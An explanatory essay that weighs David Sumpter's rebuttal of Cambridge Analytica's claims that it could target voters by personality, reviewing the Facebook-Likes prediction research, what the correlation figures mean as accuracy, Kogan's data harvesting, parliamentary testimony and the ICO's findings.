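# David Sumpter's test of Cambridge Analytica's personality-targeting claims

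## Cambridge Analytica's claim and the research behind it

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting company that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential race. It sold psychographic targeting, which means choosing or wording messages for people according to their measured or predicted personality. Campaigns had used microtargeting (sending different messages to small groups of voters based on data about them) for more than a decade, but the company's offer was unusual because it used personality. It said it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States, partly from data such as Facebook Likes, which record that a user has endorsed a page, such as that of a band, brand or politician.

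For the 2018 book *Outnumbered*, David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University in Sweden, rebuilt the kind of model that turns Facebook Likes into personality scores. Sumpter found the model weak and concluded that Cambridge Analytica had exaggerated. Whether that conclusion was fair depends on what the company promised and on a small body of earlier academic research.

### The company and its pitch

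Cambridge Analytica's parent, the British firm SCL Group, ran campaigns meant to change people's behaviour for military, development, commercial and electoral clients. In *Could Cambridge Analytica Have Delivered Donald Trump’s 2016 Presidential Victory?*, Laterza (2021) traces Cambridge Analytica to a partnership between SCL, the billionaire Robert Mercer, his daughter Rebekah, and Steve Bannon, a former editor of the right-wing site Breitbart. The two firms were hard to distinguish. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, Alexander Nix ran both Cambridge Analytica and SCL's elections business, and SCL signed contracts on Cambridge Analytica's behalf.

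The Cruz campaign was the first big showcase for Cambridge Analytica's methods. Hamburger (2015) reported in *Cruz Campaign Credits Psychological Data, Analytics for Success* that the company had surveyed more than 150,000households and scored people on five personality traits, and that Cruz officials said the models used Facebook Likes. The campaign then renamed the categories and added some of its own. A volunteer's phone might label the person at the door a "stoic traditionalist" and recommend a warm, confident tone that got straight to the point. Cruz won Iowa but dropped out in May 2016, and the company moved to Trump's campaign the next month. *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (Grassegger, 2016) reports that Trump paid the company $5 million in September alone.

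That same month, Nix gave the best-known version of the pitch at the Concordia Summit in New York. He called it ridiculous that other campaigns still sent the same message to all women or all African Americans. He said Cambridge Analytica could "predict the personality of every single adult" in the country, some 220 million people. Fox 5 NY's *Can big data analysis swing a political election?* quotes the reasoning that personality drives behaviour, which influences how people vote.

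Nix's example was gun rights. For a "highly neurotic and conscientious audience" the slide showed a burglar's hand smashing a window, with the gun as an insurance policy. For a "closed and agreeable audience", people who care about tradition and family, it showed a man and a child out shooting ducks at sunset. The issue and the position were the same, and only the reason for holding it changed. (Hamburger had described the same two pictures nine months earlier, but with the duck hunt going to people who scored *high* on openness "or traditional values". In the standard model those are close to opposites. Either something got lost in the reporting or the matching rules were less settled than the slides suggested.)

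After the election, Cambridge Analytica said in a press release that its "revolutionary approach to data-driven communication" had played an integral part in Trump's win.

For a claim like that to be true, several things have to go right in a row:

1. The company collects data on voters.
2. It predicts each voter's personality from the data, accurately enough to be useful.
3. It matches a message to the personality, and the message reaches that voter.
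4. The message changes a vote, by persuasion (changing whom the person supports) or by mobilisation (changing whether the person votes at all).

Success at one step in the chain is little evidence of success at the next. A firm could hold a lot of data and predict badly from it, or predict well and write advertisements that persuade nobody. Delivery could also fail. For *Ted Cruz Campaign Takes Voter Micro-Targeting To Next Level*, Detrow (2016) followed Cruz volunteers door to door in South Carolina and New Hampshire and found that some ignored the tailored scripts because talking normally worked better. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist who studies microtargeting, told Detrow that different arguments work on the same person at different times, and doubted that the extra information was worth the effort of collecting it.

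The academic research that lent the company its credibility was almost entirely about the prediction of personality.

### Predicting personality from Likes

The five traits are the Big Five, often known by the acronym OCEAN: openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires in which people rate how well statements such as "I panic easily" describe them. The answers add up to a score for each trait. Each trait is a continuous scale with most people near the middle, so "a neurotic voter" is shorthand for somebody towards the high end of the neuroticism scale.

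Nobody can get a whole electorate to fill in a personality questionnaire, but research at the University of Cambridge offered a possible alternative. David Stillwell had built myPersonality there, a Facebook quiz application that gave people their personality scores and asked whether they would share their profile data for research. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used these volunteers' data to test how much a person's Likes reveal about them.

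The researchers started with 58,466 American volunteers and everything those people had Liked. The average was 170 Likes per person, but the median was 68 because a minority Liked a great many pages. The researchers arranged the data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, putting a 1 where the user had Liked the item and a 0 everywhere else. About 10 million of the table's more than three billion cells held a 1, so roughly 99.7% were zeros.

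The goal was to run a regression, a statistical method that combines many inputs into one predicted score or probability. But the data had 55,814 columns, nearly as many as there were people. A regression run directly on that many columns can fit the volunteers' scores almost perfectly by luck, using a combination of Likes that is useless for predicting anyone else's.

So Kosinski and colleagues first compressed the table, using singular value decomposition. The idea is that Likes come in patterns. Somebody who Likes one heavy metal band will tend to Like others, so dozens of columns largely repeat each other, and a single number for how closely a person's Likes follow the heavy metal pattern could replace most of them. (Real patterns are seldom that easy to name.) The method finds the one pattern that reproduces as much of the table as any single pattern can, then the pattern that captures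 as much as possible of what is left over, and so on. In symbols, if M is the table,

M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

where V lists how heavily each Like weighs in each pattern, Σ holds the size of each pattern, and U gives every user's position on each one. The researchers kept the top 100 patterns, or components. Each person's row of 55,814 zeros and ones shrank to 100 numbers. Up to this point the questionnaires play no part at all; the compression uses only the Likes.

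Then came the regression. For something measured on a scale, such as openness, it has the form

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's positions on the components, and the fitting procedure picks α and the βs that bring predictions closest to the questionnaire scores. For attributes with two classes, such as Democrat or Republican, the researchers used logistic regression, which puts the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve so that the answer is a probability between 0 and 1.

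The researchers checked the predictions with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until everyone had a prediction from a model fitted without their own answers. This protects well against the lucky fits described above, but it can't correct for the volunteers' differences from the electorate. Their average age was under 26, 62% were women, and all had chosen to use a personality quiz on Facebook.

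For two-class attributes, the model had an AUC of 95% for distinguishing African Americans from Caucasian Americans, 93% for men from women, and 85% for Democrats from Republicans. An AUC is the chance of telling apart one random member of each class. Given a random Democrat and a random Republican, the model gives the Democrat the higher probability of being a Democrat 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Grassegger, among others, reported the 85% as the accuracy of predicting a user's party, which is a different quantity. Of the volunteers whose political views Kosinski and colleagues had, 65% were liberal, so a rule that labelled everyone liberal would have been right about 65% of them, but its AUC would have been 50%.

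The Likes used in such predictions often had no obvious connection to the trait being predicted. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked any explicitly gay group, and Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A single Like has very little predictive value, so the model combines many of them, with each further Like contributing less than the one before.

The predictions were considerably worse for personality than for party. For personality, accuracy is measured by the correlation, r, between predicted and actual scores, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The correlation was 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion. An r of 0.43 does not mean the predictions were right 43% of the time. The other three traits were at about 0.3. In *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, van der Linden gives 0.30 for agreeableness and 0.29 for conscientiousness,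 and the 2013 paper reports no more than 0.30 for any of the three.

The two audiences for Nix's gun advertisements were "neurotic and conscientious" and "closed and agreeable". Three of those four labels refer to the traits that Likes predict least well.

Kosinski and colleagues responded to the charge that these correlations are low by arguing that the questionnaires are imperfect too. When the same people take a personality test twice, their scores do not agree perfectly, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is the test's retest reliability. For openness it was 0.50, not far above the model's 0.43, and they concluded that a person's Likes are "roughly as informative" about openness as the test score itself. For the other traits, the model's correlations were about half the questionnaire's reliability.

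The personality test had only 20 questions for five traits, and a test that short is noisy, so matching its accuracy is not very impressive. The noise also makes the model look worse than it is, since no model can predict random error in somebody's answers. Psychologists usually correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. For openness, that gives 0.43 / √0.50, or about 0.61, as an estimate of how well Likes track the underlying trait. For a trait with a correlation of 0.30 and a reliability of around 0.60, it gives about 0.39. Likes therefore probably track openness better than the 0.43 figure suggests, but the traits in the gun example remain hard to predict even after the correction.

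The 2013 paper also suggested that online insurance advertisements might use its predictions to emphasise security for neurotic users and stress threats for emotionally stable ones. Nix's slide showed nearly the opposite approach, with the smashed window aimed at the neurotic audience. Both rules sound plausible, but knowing someone's personality does not tell you which message will work on them, and the 2013 study did not test any messages.

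### Better than a spouse?

This line of research became famous with a follow-up by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. It compared personality judgments made by a model using Facebook Likes with those made by people's Facebook friends. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-question personality test, and some also had a friend fill in a short questionnaire about them. Averaged over the five traits, the model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments.

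The model's accuracy grew with the number of Likes. In the version published in the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, it needed ten Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. These comparisons led to headlines such as Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why Facebook knows you better than your mum* (2015). The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to beat a parent but not a spouse. The accuracy figures for spouses, relatives and colleagues came from an earlier meta-analysis of how well people judge each other. Youyou and colleagues did not test the volunteers' own families.

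Some of the difference between the 2013 correlations of 0.3 to 0.43 and the 2015 figure of 0.56 arises because only the 2015 correlations are corrected for measurement error. Youyou and colleagues adjusted for the unreliability of the volunteers' self-ratings and, in the friends' case, of the friends' ratings too, but treated the computer's predictions as free of such error. This helped the friends more than the computer, so the correction does not explain why the computer did better. The adjustment to the computer's figure was probably small, because a 100-question test is fairly reliable. If its reliability was 0.90, the correlation before correction was about 0.53. The longer test must also account for part of the remaining gain over 2013, since the scores to be predicted contained less noise.

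Both studies measured accuracy against the person's own questionnaire answers. A spouse may know a good deal about someone that no questionnaire covers, including how they are likely to vote. Beating a friend at guessing test scores is also only a relative achievement, because people are mediocre at the task too. It leaves open whether an accuracy of 0.56 is good enough to run a campaign on.

### How Kogan gathered the data

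Facebook Likes were public by default in 2013. Facebook made them private within weeks of the first paper's publication, according to The Conversation, so anyone who wanted to collect them in bulk then needed an app that users had authorized.

SCL noticed the Cambridge research in late 2013 or early 2014 and approached people around the Psychometrics Centre, where Stillwell and Michal Kosinski worked. Accounts differ on what went wrong. According to van der Linden, Stillwell and Kosinski withdrew once they realised that the company had no interest in funding academic research. According to Grassegger, Kosinski looked SCL up, saw that it was in the business of influencing elections, and broke off contact. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics* states that the centre never worked with SCL or Cambridge Analytica and that no political organisation ever had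 permission to use the myPersonality data.

Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer in the university's psychology department who was not part of the centre, did the work. He already had a Facebook application, which mattered a great deal because Facebook had announced in April 2014 that new applications could no longer collect data about their users' friends, but existing ones could do so for another year. In late May Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, and within a week it had a contract with SCL.

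The Federal Trade Commission's account begins in the summer of 2014, when a survey firm recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and give Kogan's application access to their Facebook accounts. About half of the early participants refused that access. The survey then included a promise that the application would not download names or other identifiable information, but the application still collected participants' Facebook user IDs. Kogan had both questionnaire answers and Likes for the participants, so he could train a model similar to the 2013 one. The application also collected names, birthdates, locations and Likes from participants' friends, who had not answered the questions and mostly did not know about the data collection. Kogan used the model to give these friends personality scores. SCL and Cambridge Analytica helped match the scored people to voter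 records, first in 11 states and later, with a more limited set of personality scores, in the other 39.

Kogan generally trusted a personality score if the person had Liked at least ten pages. In the 2015 study, a computer needed ten Likes to judge someone's personality as accurately as a work colleague could. Kogan later told van der Linden, over drinks in a Cambridge pub, that the models were not very accurate.

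Press reports first put the number of people affected at about 50 million. *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (Segarra, 2018) reported in April 2018 that Facebook had raised the number to as many as 87 million. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* put about 70.5 million of them in the United States. Cambridge Analytica replied that it had licensed data on 30 million people, the number Sumpter also gives.

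These figures mostly count different things. Facebook reached 87 million by adding up every distinct friend that the roughly 270,000 application users had when they gave permission, so the figure is an upper limit on how many people's data could have leaked (Fortune, 2018). Facebook admitted that it did not know exactly what the application had passed on. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that there were 250,000 to 270,000 application users and 50 to 65 million friends, including at least 30 million identifiable US consumers. The larger numbers are relevant to privacy, but the 30 million is a better guide to what the company could do with personality scores, because a campaign can use a score only if someone can match it to a voter.

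Even if Kogan's application had reached all 70.5 million Americans in Facebook's estimate, the most generous count, about two thirds of the 220 million adults Nix said the company had profiled would have had no Likes in the data. Their scores must have come from elsewhere. Nix told Detrow that the company surveyed hundreds of thousands of people with a 120-question test and then inferred everyone else's personality from people who "look like you" in data such as voting records, magazine subscriptions and car ownership. Kosinski and colleagues thought that purchase histories and browsing records would probably reveal as much as Likes do, but they had tested only Likes.

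## Sumpter's regressions and what their accuracy means

Nobody outside Cambridge Analytica could examine its models, so Sumpter built a similar one from public data. His book *Outnumbered*, published in June 2018, treats several much-discussed algorithms this way. Brian Clegg writes in his review that Sumpter often builds a model that imitates the algorithm and then shows "how feeble it really is".

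### The data

Laterza writes that Sumpter used anonymised data on 20,000 Facebook users that Kosinski and his colleagues had released for psychology students. This was almost certainly the sample that Kosinski, Wang and colleagues (2016) published with *Mining Big Data to Extract Patterns and Predict Real-Life Outcomes*, a tutorial with code on compressing a large data set and making predictions from it.

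Omelianenko (2017), in *Applying Deep Machine Learning for psycho-demographic profiling of Internet users*, downloaded the full sample and counted 110,728 American users and about 1.6 million different Likes. Most of that data is no use to a regression, because at least half of the Likes belonged to only one user and half of the users had 22 Likes or fewer. Following the tutorial's advice, Omelianenko dropped every Like with fewer than 150 users and every user with fewer than 50 Likes. That left 19,742 people and 8,523 Likes. Sumpter probably trimmed the data in the same way, since his sample had about 20,000 people.

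If so, the test favored the method. The trimming removes 82% of the people, and those who remain have a median of 106 Likes each. When Omelianenko tried much looser limits, the predictions got worse. Kogan, by contrast, was willing to trust a score based on ten Likes.

### Party

Sumpter began with politics. The model correctly identified users as Democrats or Republicans in eight of nine attempts, and was still 85% accurate after he removed the obviously political Likes. Clegg quotes a tongue-in-cheek suggestion that, based on these results, Democrats could "focus on getting the vote out among Harry Potter fans", while Republicans could target campers and Starbucks drinkers.

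But Sumpter could not train or test the model on the 76% of users who had not stated a party allegiance, which led him to raise two objections.

One of Sumpter's arguments is that a campaign has little to gain from finding committed partisans, because they have already made up their minds. This is a good argument about persuasion, but it doesn't work for mobilisation, which aims to find people who already support the campaign and get them to vote. The Harry Potter joke is about mobilisation. Laterza points out that later in the book Sumpter writes approvingly about a Facebook experiment in which a small nudge raised turnout.

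The other objection is that Harry Potter fans in general may not resemble those who declared a party. Suppose that out of 1,000 fans, 240 state an allegiance, and 160 of those are Democrats. A model trained on those 240 would estimate that fans lean Democratic by two to one. The other 760 might lean the same way, split evenly, or not care about politics at all, and the data can't show which. Cross-validation doesn't solve this, because the people held back for testing have all declared a party too.

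This is better described as a problem of generalising from an unrepresentative sample than as a case of confusing correlation with causation, which is how Sumpter presents it. For the prediction to be useful, the link between reading Harry Potter and being a Democrat has to hold among the voters a campaign wants to reach, but the campaign doesn't need to know whether reading the books makes anyone a Democrat. Kosinski and colleagues likewise didn't need to know why intelligent people Liked curly fries.

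Many party allegiances were missing from the data, so Omelianenko filled the gaps with statistical guesses and then tested how well Likes predicted the completed set. The AUC was 68%, compared with 85% in the 2013 study. Because many of the "right answers" were guesses, the lower figure doesn't show that Likes predict party badly, and it would be wrong to quote it as a failed replication.

The missing party data are a less serious problem for personality, because Omelianenko reported no missing values in any other column and the model could learn from everyone. There is still the more general worry that people who take personality quizzes on Facebook differ from the electorate.

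Party, in any case, was not what set Cambridge Analytica's offer apart.

### Personality, and what "60% right" means

Sumpter's model was much weaker on personality. According to Laterza, it was right about 60% of the time for four of the five traits and about two thirds of the time for openness, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those numbers sound much worse than the published research, which reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.43 and led to headlines about computers judging personality better than a spouse can. To compare them, we need to know what Sumpter counted as a correct prediction. Laterza doesn't define it, and it isn't obvious, because neuroticism is scored on a scale and a prediction of 3.1 for someone who scored 3.4 is neither right nor wrong.

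One natural definition splits people at the median, so that the model is right when it puts somebody in the correct half. Another takes two people at random and asks which is more neurotic, so that the model is right when it ranks them correctly. This is pairwise accuracy. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), both definitions give the same answer:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

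Here r is the correlation, and the arcsine is in radians. For the median split, the model is right when a person's predicted and actual scores fall on the same side of the average. The formula is the standard result for how often this happens with two normal variables that have correlation r. For pairs, the model ranks two people correctly when the difference between their predicted scores has the same sign as the difference between their actual scores. These differences are also normal with correlation r, so the same formula applies.

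As expected, the formula gives 50% accuracy when r = 0 and 100% when r = 1. Between those values, accuracy rises slowly at first. A correlation of 0.30 gives 60%, 0.43 gives 64%, and 0.50 gives exactly two thirds. A model would need a correlation of about 0.89 to rank 85% of pairs correctly.

The table applies the formula to the 2013 study and to Omelianenko's regressions, which use what is probably Sumpter's own data set.

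| Trait | 2013 study: r | Pairs ranked correctly | Omelianenko: r | Pairs ranked correctly | Sumpter: "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 64% | 0.44 | 65% | about 67% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 59% | 0.26 | 58% | about 60% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 63% | 0.30 | 60% | about 60% |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 60% | 0.24 | 58% | about 60% |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 60% | 0.29 | 59% | about 60% |

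So Sumpter did not catch the Cambridge researchers in an exaggeration. His model was about as accurate as theirs, and "60% right" and "a correlation of 0.30" are two ways of saying the same thing. (Sumpter may instead have reported an AUC, comparing a random person from the upper half of the scale with one from the lower half. That is an easier test, because it leaves out pairs from the same half. On Omelianenko's correlations it would give 61 to 64% for four of the traits and 70% for openness, which is still close to what Sumpter found.)

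The choice of unit greatly affects how such results sound. Omelianenko prints correlations as percentages under the heading of prediction accuracy, so openness appears as "44.02%". That corresponds to ranking 65% of pairs correctly, but a reader could easily take it to be worse than tossing a coin.

A Likes model can't be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because even personality questionnaires don't agree perfectly with each other. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) notes that short questionnaires meant to measure the same trait correlate at about 0.75. By the formula, two such questionnaires would put a pair of people in the same order about 77% of the time. That is 27 points better than guessing, which gets 50%, while a Likes model with r = 0.30 is 10 points better than guessing.

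### Individuals and groups

Sumpter's main argument is that a true scientific finding need not make a reliable algorithm. Kosinski and colleagues had shown that Likes carry information about personality. With tens of thousands of volunteers, they could be very sure of this even though the information was slight. But that doesn't mean anyone can tell from a person's Likes whether that person is neurotic. When the model classifies someone as more neurotic than average, it will be wrong about four times in ten.

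This is hard to dispute as a point about individuals. Omelianenko had already concluded from similar data that it was "not feasible yet" to estimate a person's psychological profile accurately from Likes alone.

Cambridge Analytica did claim to know the personality of every adult, so Sumpter's argument applies to what Nix said on stage. But a campaign doesn't have to be right about any particular person, because it sends messages to lists of people, and a list can be useful even when many of the people on it don't belong there.

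Suppose a campaign scores a million voters with a model whose correlation for neuroticism is 0.30, and picks the 100,000 with the highest predictions. If scores are normally distributed, the predictions for this top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The voters' actual scores average only about 0.53 standard deviations above it, because the correlation shrinks the gap (0.30 × 1.75). About 71,000 of the 100,000 will be more neurotic than the median voter, but only about 22,000 will be in the most neurotic tenth. A random list of the same size would have about 50,000 and 10,000, respectively.

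Whether such a list is worth paying for depends on the messages. Suppose an advertisement wins over a small share of people above the median and puts off an equal share of those below it. If it is sent to everybody, the gains and losses cancel. Sending it only to the list wins over more people than it puts off, because it reaches 71 people above the median for every 29 below. The list helps only if the advertisement affects the two groups differently, and without that difference even a perfect personality test would add nothing.

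Accuracy falls when a message depends on more than one trait, as Nix's burglar advertisement did. If a model is right 60% of the time about which half of the scale a person falls in for each of two independent traits, it will be right about both for 36% of the people it places in the upper half of each, compared with 25% by chance. A campaign could improve this accuracy by targeting only the people with the most extreme predictions, but its list of targets would be much shorter.

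Marengo and Montag similarly conclude that predictions from Facebook data are not accurate enough to assess individuals but "may provide useful information" about groups.

Sumpter's own conclusion was stronger. In *How I stopped worrying and learned to love algorithms*, an extract from the book, he writes that Cambridge Analytica sold personality targeting without having "the tools or the data" to do it. He also recalls telling people at a party that the company "had nothing to do with Trump's election success".

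The regressions support a narrower claim, that a model of this type, given only Likes, predicts any one person's personality poorly. They don't show what other data the company had, as Laterza objects. They also contain no information about messages or votes, so they can't show that the company had no effect on the election. The claim that the company "doesn't have the tools" is too strong if the tool only has to sort voters into lists that are somewhat better than random.

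### Could a better model do much more?

Sumpter tested a simple method, and a richer company might have used a more sophisticated one. Omelianenko tried neural networks, which can pick up combinations of Likes that a linear regression misses. The best network had a single hidden layer, and adding more layers made the results worse. It raised the correlation for openness from 0.44 to 0.51 and for neuroticism from 0.29 to 0.36, with gains of about 0.03 for the other three traits. For neuroticism, this raises the chance of correctly picking the more neurotic of two people from 59% to 62%. Even that improvement may be slightly overstated, since Omelianenko chose the network's settings by comparing the scores they produced.

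A more serious challenge comes from a Cambridge doctoral thesis based on myPersonality data, *Assessment of individual differences in online social networks using machine learning* (Idani, 2017). Idani agreed that the usual combination of compression and linear regression could not match a questionnaire, and replaced both methods.

Singular value decomposition doesn't use the trait to be predicted, so it can discard a rare Like that is very informative about, say, agreeableness. Idani's method keeps the data that are useful for predicting the trait. It then uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression that gives each pattern a fixed weight, so the same Like can mean different things for different people. Idani concludes that the resulting scores were as reliable as questionnaires and related as well to other facts about a person.

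If that result holds up, the weakness Sumpter found lies in the method rather than the Likes. But this is a strong result to rest on a single thesis, and matching a questionnaire's reliability doesn't mean agreeing with its scores. A test can give consistent answers and still measure something slightly different from what it was meant to. The thesis is also from September 2017, ten months after the election, so it is better evidence of what became possible than of what Cambridge Analytica had.

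Pooled results are closer to Sumpter's. A review by Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018) put the correlation between social media data and personality at between 0.30 and 0.40, depending on the trait. Some of the studies it included had only correlated one kind of activity with personality, without building a predictive model. Marengo and Montag repeated the analysis using only predictive models based on Facebook data. Across 23 studies, they found an average correlation of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.43), equivalent to ranking 61% of pairs of people correctly. Extraversion was the easiest trait to predict, at 0.39, and agreeableness the hardest, at 0.28.

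The results behind the average vary widely. Markovikj and colleagues (2013) reported correlations of 0.59 to 0.71, but they had only 250 users and did not test the model on people whose data hadn't been used to build it. Nave and colleagues (2018) used the Likes of 21,929 people, did run that test, and got correlations of 0.17 to 0.30.

The 23 studies are also not fully independent, because 17 of them used data from Stillwell and Kosinski's myPersonality project. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), a review of the wider field, likewise found that this was the most reused data set. Most of what we know about Likes and personality therefore comes from one group of quiz-takers, whom new researchers can no longer study because the project stopped sharing its data with other academics in 2018.

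One of Marengo and Montag's findings favours Cambridge Analytica, which had plenty of demographic and consumer data. Models that combined several kinds of data, such as Likes and the text of people's posts, had correlations about 0.24 higher than models that used only one kind. Including demographic information such as age and sex was associated with a gain of the same size. But these are comparisons between different studies, some of them tiny, and a campaign that already knows a voter's age and sex can use them without a personality score. A fair test would measure how much the score adds to the data the campaign already has. The score's correlation with a questionnaire doesn't measure this.

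Sumpter was still making the broader case in November 2018, when he called reports of what algorithms can achieve "rather exaggerated" in an interview for Uppsala University's *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of a bacterium*. He argued that people and algorithms are about equally reliable at making assessments. The study behind the headlines about spouses fits that view better than one might expect, because its correlations, when put through the formula, mean that the computer ranks about 69% of pairs correctly and a friend about 66%.

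## What insiders and company documents show

Sumpter had to work out Cambridge Analytica's model from published research, but Aleksandr Kogan and a fellow psychologist, Joseph Chancellor, had built the part that turned Facebook Likes into personality scores. In 2018 Kogan described that work to Sumpter, the UK Parliament and Matthew Hindman, a researcher who studies machine learning.

### Kogan's account of the model

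Hindman suspected that the model resembled the one in the 2013 Cambridge study and emailed Kogan to ask. According to Hindman's article in The Conversation, *How Cambridge Analytica’s Facebook targeting model really worked*, he was nearly right. Kogan had avoided singular value decomposition because it can struggle when some users have far more Likes than others. He called his method "a multi-step co-occurrence approach" and gave no details, but confirmed that it was similar. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.3 for all five traits.

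In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan told Parliament that the personality scores were right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. That is about the accuracy Sumpter found, but Kogan made it sound much worse.

Kogan didn't define "right", but his numbers fit well if the model had to place people in the correct third (low, middle or high) on each trait. With a correlation of 0.3, it would do this about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. If the traits are independent, it would get all five right for 0.42⁵, or 1.3% of people, and all five wrong for 0.58⁵, or 6.6%. Guessing would get all five right for 0.4% and all five wrong for 13%. Sorting people into halves would be just as valid and would reverse the comparison Kogan gave Parliament, since the model would then get all five traits right for 8% of people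 and all five wrong for 1%.

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) for 24 April records another comparison Sumpter made, based on predicting the ages of Americans, whose average he put at 41. Random guesses would be off by about 27 years, and answering "41" every time by about 19. Predictions as accurate as his personality scores would be off by 18, but they would put most people in middle age. Stretching them until they are as spread out as real ages raises the error to 22 years. That is worse than always answering "41", which is presumably why his written evidence called the scores "less accurate than assuming everyone is average".

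All of these figures follow from the same correlation of 0.3. If ages have a standard deviation of 19 years, the typical error is 19 × √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 18 years before stretching and 19 × √(2(1 − 0.3)) ≈ 22 years after it. The arithmetic is right, but these errors measure how far off each prediction is, and a campaign choosing whom to contact mostly needs to rank people. Stretching the scores doesn't change the ranking, while assuming that everyone is average provides no ranking.

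Kogan accepted that weak predictions can be useful in bulk. Trying to predict Paul Farrelly, one of the MPs questioning him, was "impossible", he said, but predicting people's responses in aggregate had value. (He was talking about forecasting surveys, which is easier than picking out targets for an advertisement.)

Kogan also argued that the project made no sense as a way to run Facebook ads. A campaign that wanted to reach extroverts could give 10,000 people a personality test, upload the email addresses of the 2,000 most extroverted, and ask Facebook to find similar users. Facebook would search its whole user base using far more information than Likes, whereas Kogan's scores covered about 15% of the population. When asked what his work for SCL had been worth, he said, "Given what we know now, nothing. Literally, nothing."

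This argument shows at most that SCL wasted its money. If Kogan is right about Facebook's tools, SCL could have targeted people by personality more easily and without harvesting data. The argument also doesn't apply to doorstep visits or emails, for which a campaign needs scores attached to names.

### Kogan, Nix and the whistleblowers

Kogan had good reasons to play down the work. Facebook's deputy general counsel had called it a "scam" and a "fraud", and Kogan would have done less harm if the data were worthless. Hindman noted this incentive and still thought the stated accuracy was "a bit low, but plausible". That figure is close to the average in Marengo and Montag's review. Kogan therefore probably didn't understate the accuracy, though he chose unflattering ways to present it.

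Alexander Nix's statements are weak evidence of how accurate the targeting was, because he had reason to exaggerate it to clients and to play down Kogan's work when MPs asked where his data came from. In February 2018 he told their committee that the research by Kogan's company had "proved to be fruitless" and that the company had supplied no data. Kogan called the denial a "total fabrication".

SCL's spending is more informative. By Kogan's account, SCL spent about $800,000 on survey participants and then paid his company £230,000 to extend the data from 11 states to the whole country, so it evidently thought the data was worth something. But the second delivery contained fewer personality analyses. SCL instead asked for data on who was friends with whom and whether each person had Liked any of about 500 pages, some of them for political figures. A Like for a politician is some evidence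 of a voter's party, even without a personality score.

Christopher Wylie, SCL's research director until 2014, had given MPs a very different account four weeks before Kogan. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) for 27 March, he called Kogan's data "the foundational dataset of the company". To explain what he meant by targeting people's "inner demons", he said that people who score high on both openness and neuroticism are more prone to conspiratorial thinking. He said a campaign could find these people, surround them online with stories that Obama was planning to stay for a third term, and let them start a trend as early adopters.

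In *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie*, Wylie added that the company had trained all its models, including those for party and turnout, on Kogan's Facebook data. If so, even a campaign that never used that data directly would have used models derived from it. He also dismissed the company's explanation that it had no time to update its personality models for Trump, arguing that personality is stable and a voter's score from the Cruz campaign would still be usable.

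Wylie is a first-hand witness to what the company set out to do, and he gave the committee contracts and emails that support his account of the purchase. But he had left before the 2016 campaign, and he offered little evidence that the method worked. He said that advertisements from AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked with SCL, got 5% to 7% of people to take an action such as donating or signing up, compared with the usual 1% or 2%. Good advertisements or good lists of any kind could explain those rates. In response to the objection that nobody had shown psychological profiling to work, he cited academic studies but no company results. He and Kogan had also fallen out over an exchange of data between their companies, and each accused the other of misleading people.

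Brittany Kaiser worked in business development at Cambridge Analytica from late 2014 to early 2018, so she was there for the election. She and Wylie both told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had helped the Cruz and Trump campaigns, according to Guernsey Press' *Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row ‘highly inaccurate’, says academic* (2018). In a 2019 memoir, she wrote that the company held about 5,000 data points on every American adult. But Kaiser sold the service and did not build the models, and she writes that the company would not go into detail about which datasets it owned. The documents she later leaked are more useful than her account.

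### What the regulator found

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviewed 42 of the company's laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct how the company had processed personal data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the methods were mostly ordinary. SCL's data scientists downloaded free, widely used software, tried many ready-made types of model on each dataset, and looked for the combination that predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this.

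The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on. The ICO thought their accuracy was "likely much lower" for new people, though it gave no figures. It also found internal messages in which staff doubted the predictions were reliable and worried that the company's public statements didn't match its actual work. These doubts are some of the best evidence against the sales pitch, because staff had no obvious reason to play down their own models to one another.

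SCL's marketing material promised "over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million American adults. The ICO's partial list of its datasets in September 2015 looks like this:

| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
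| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

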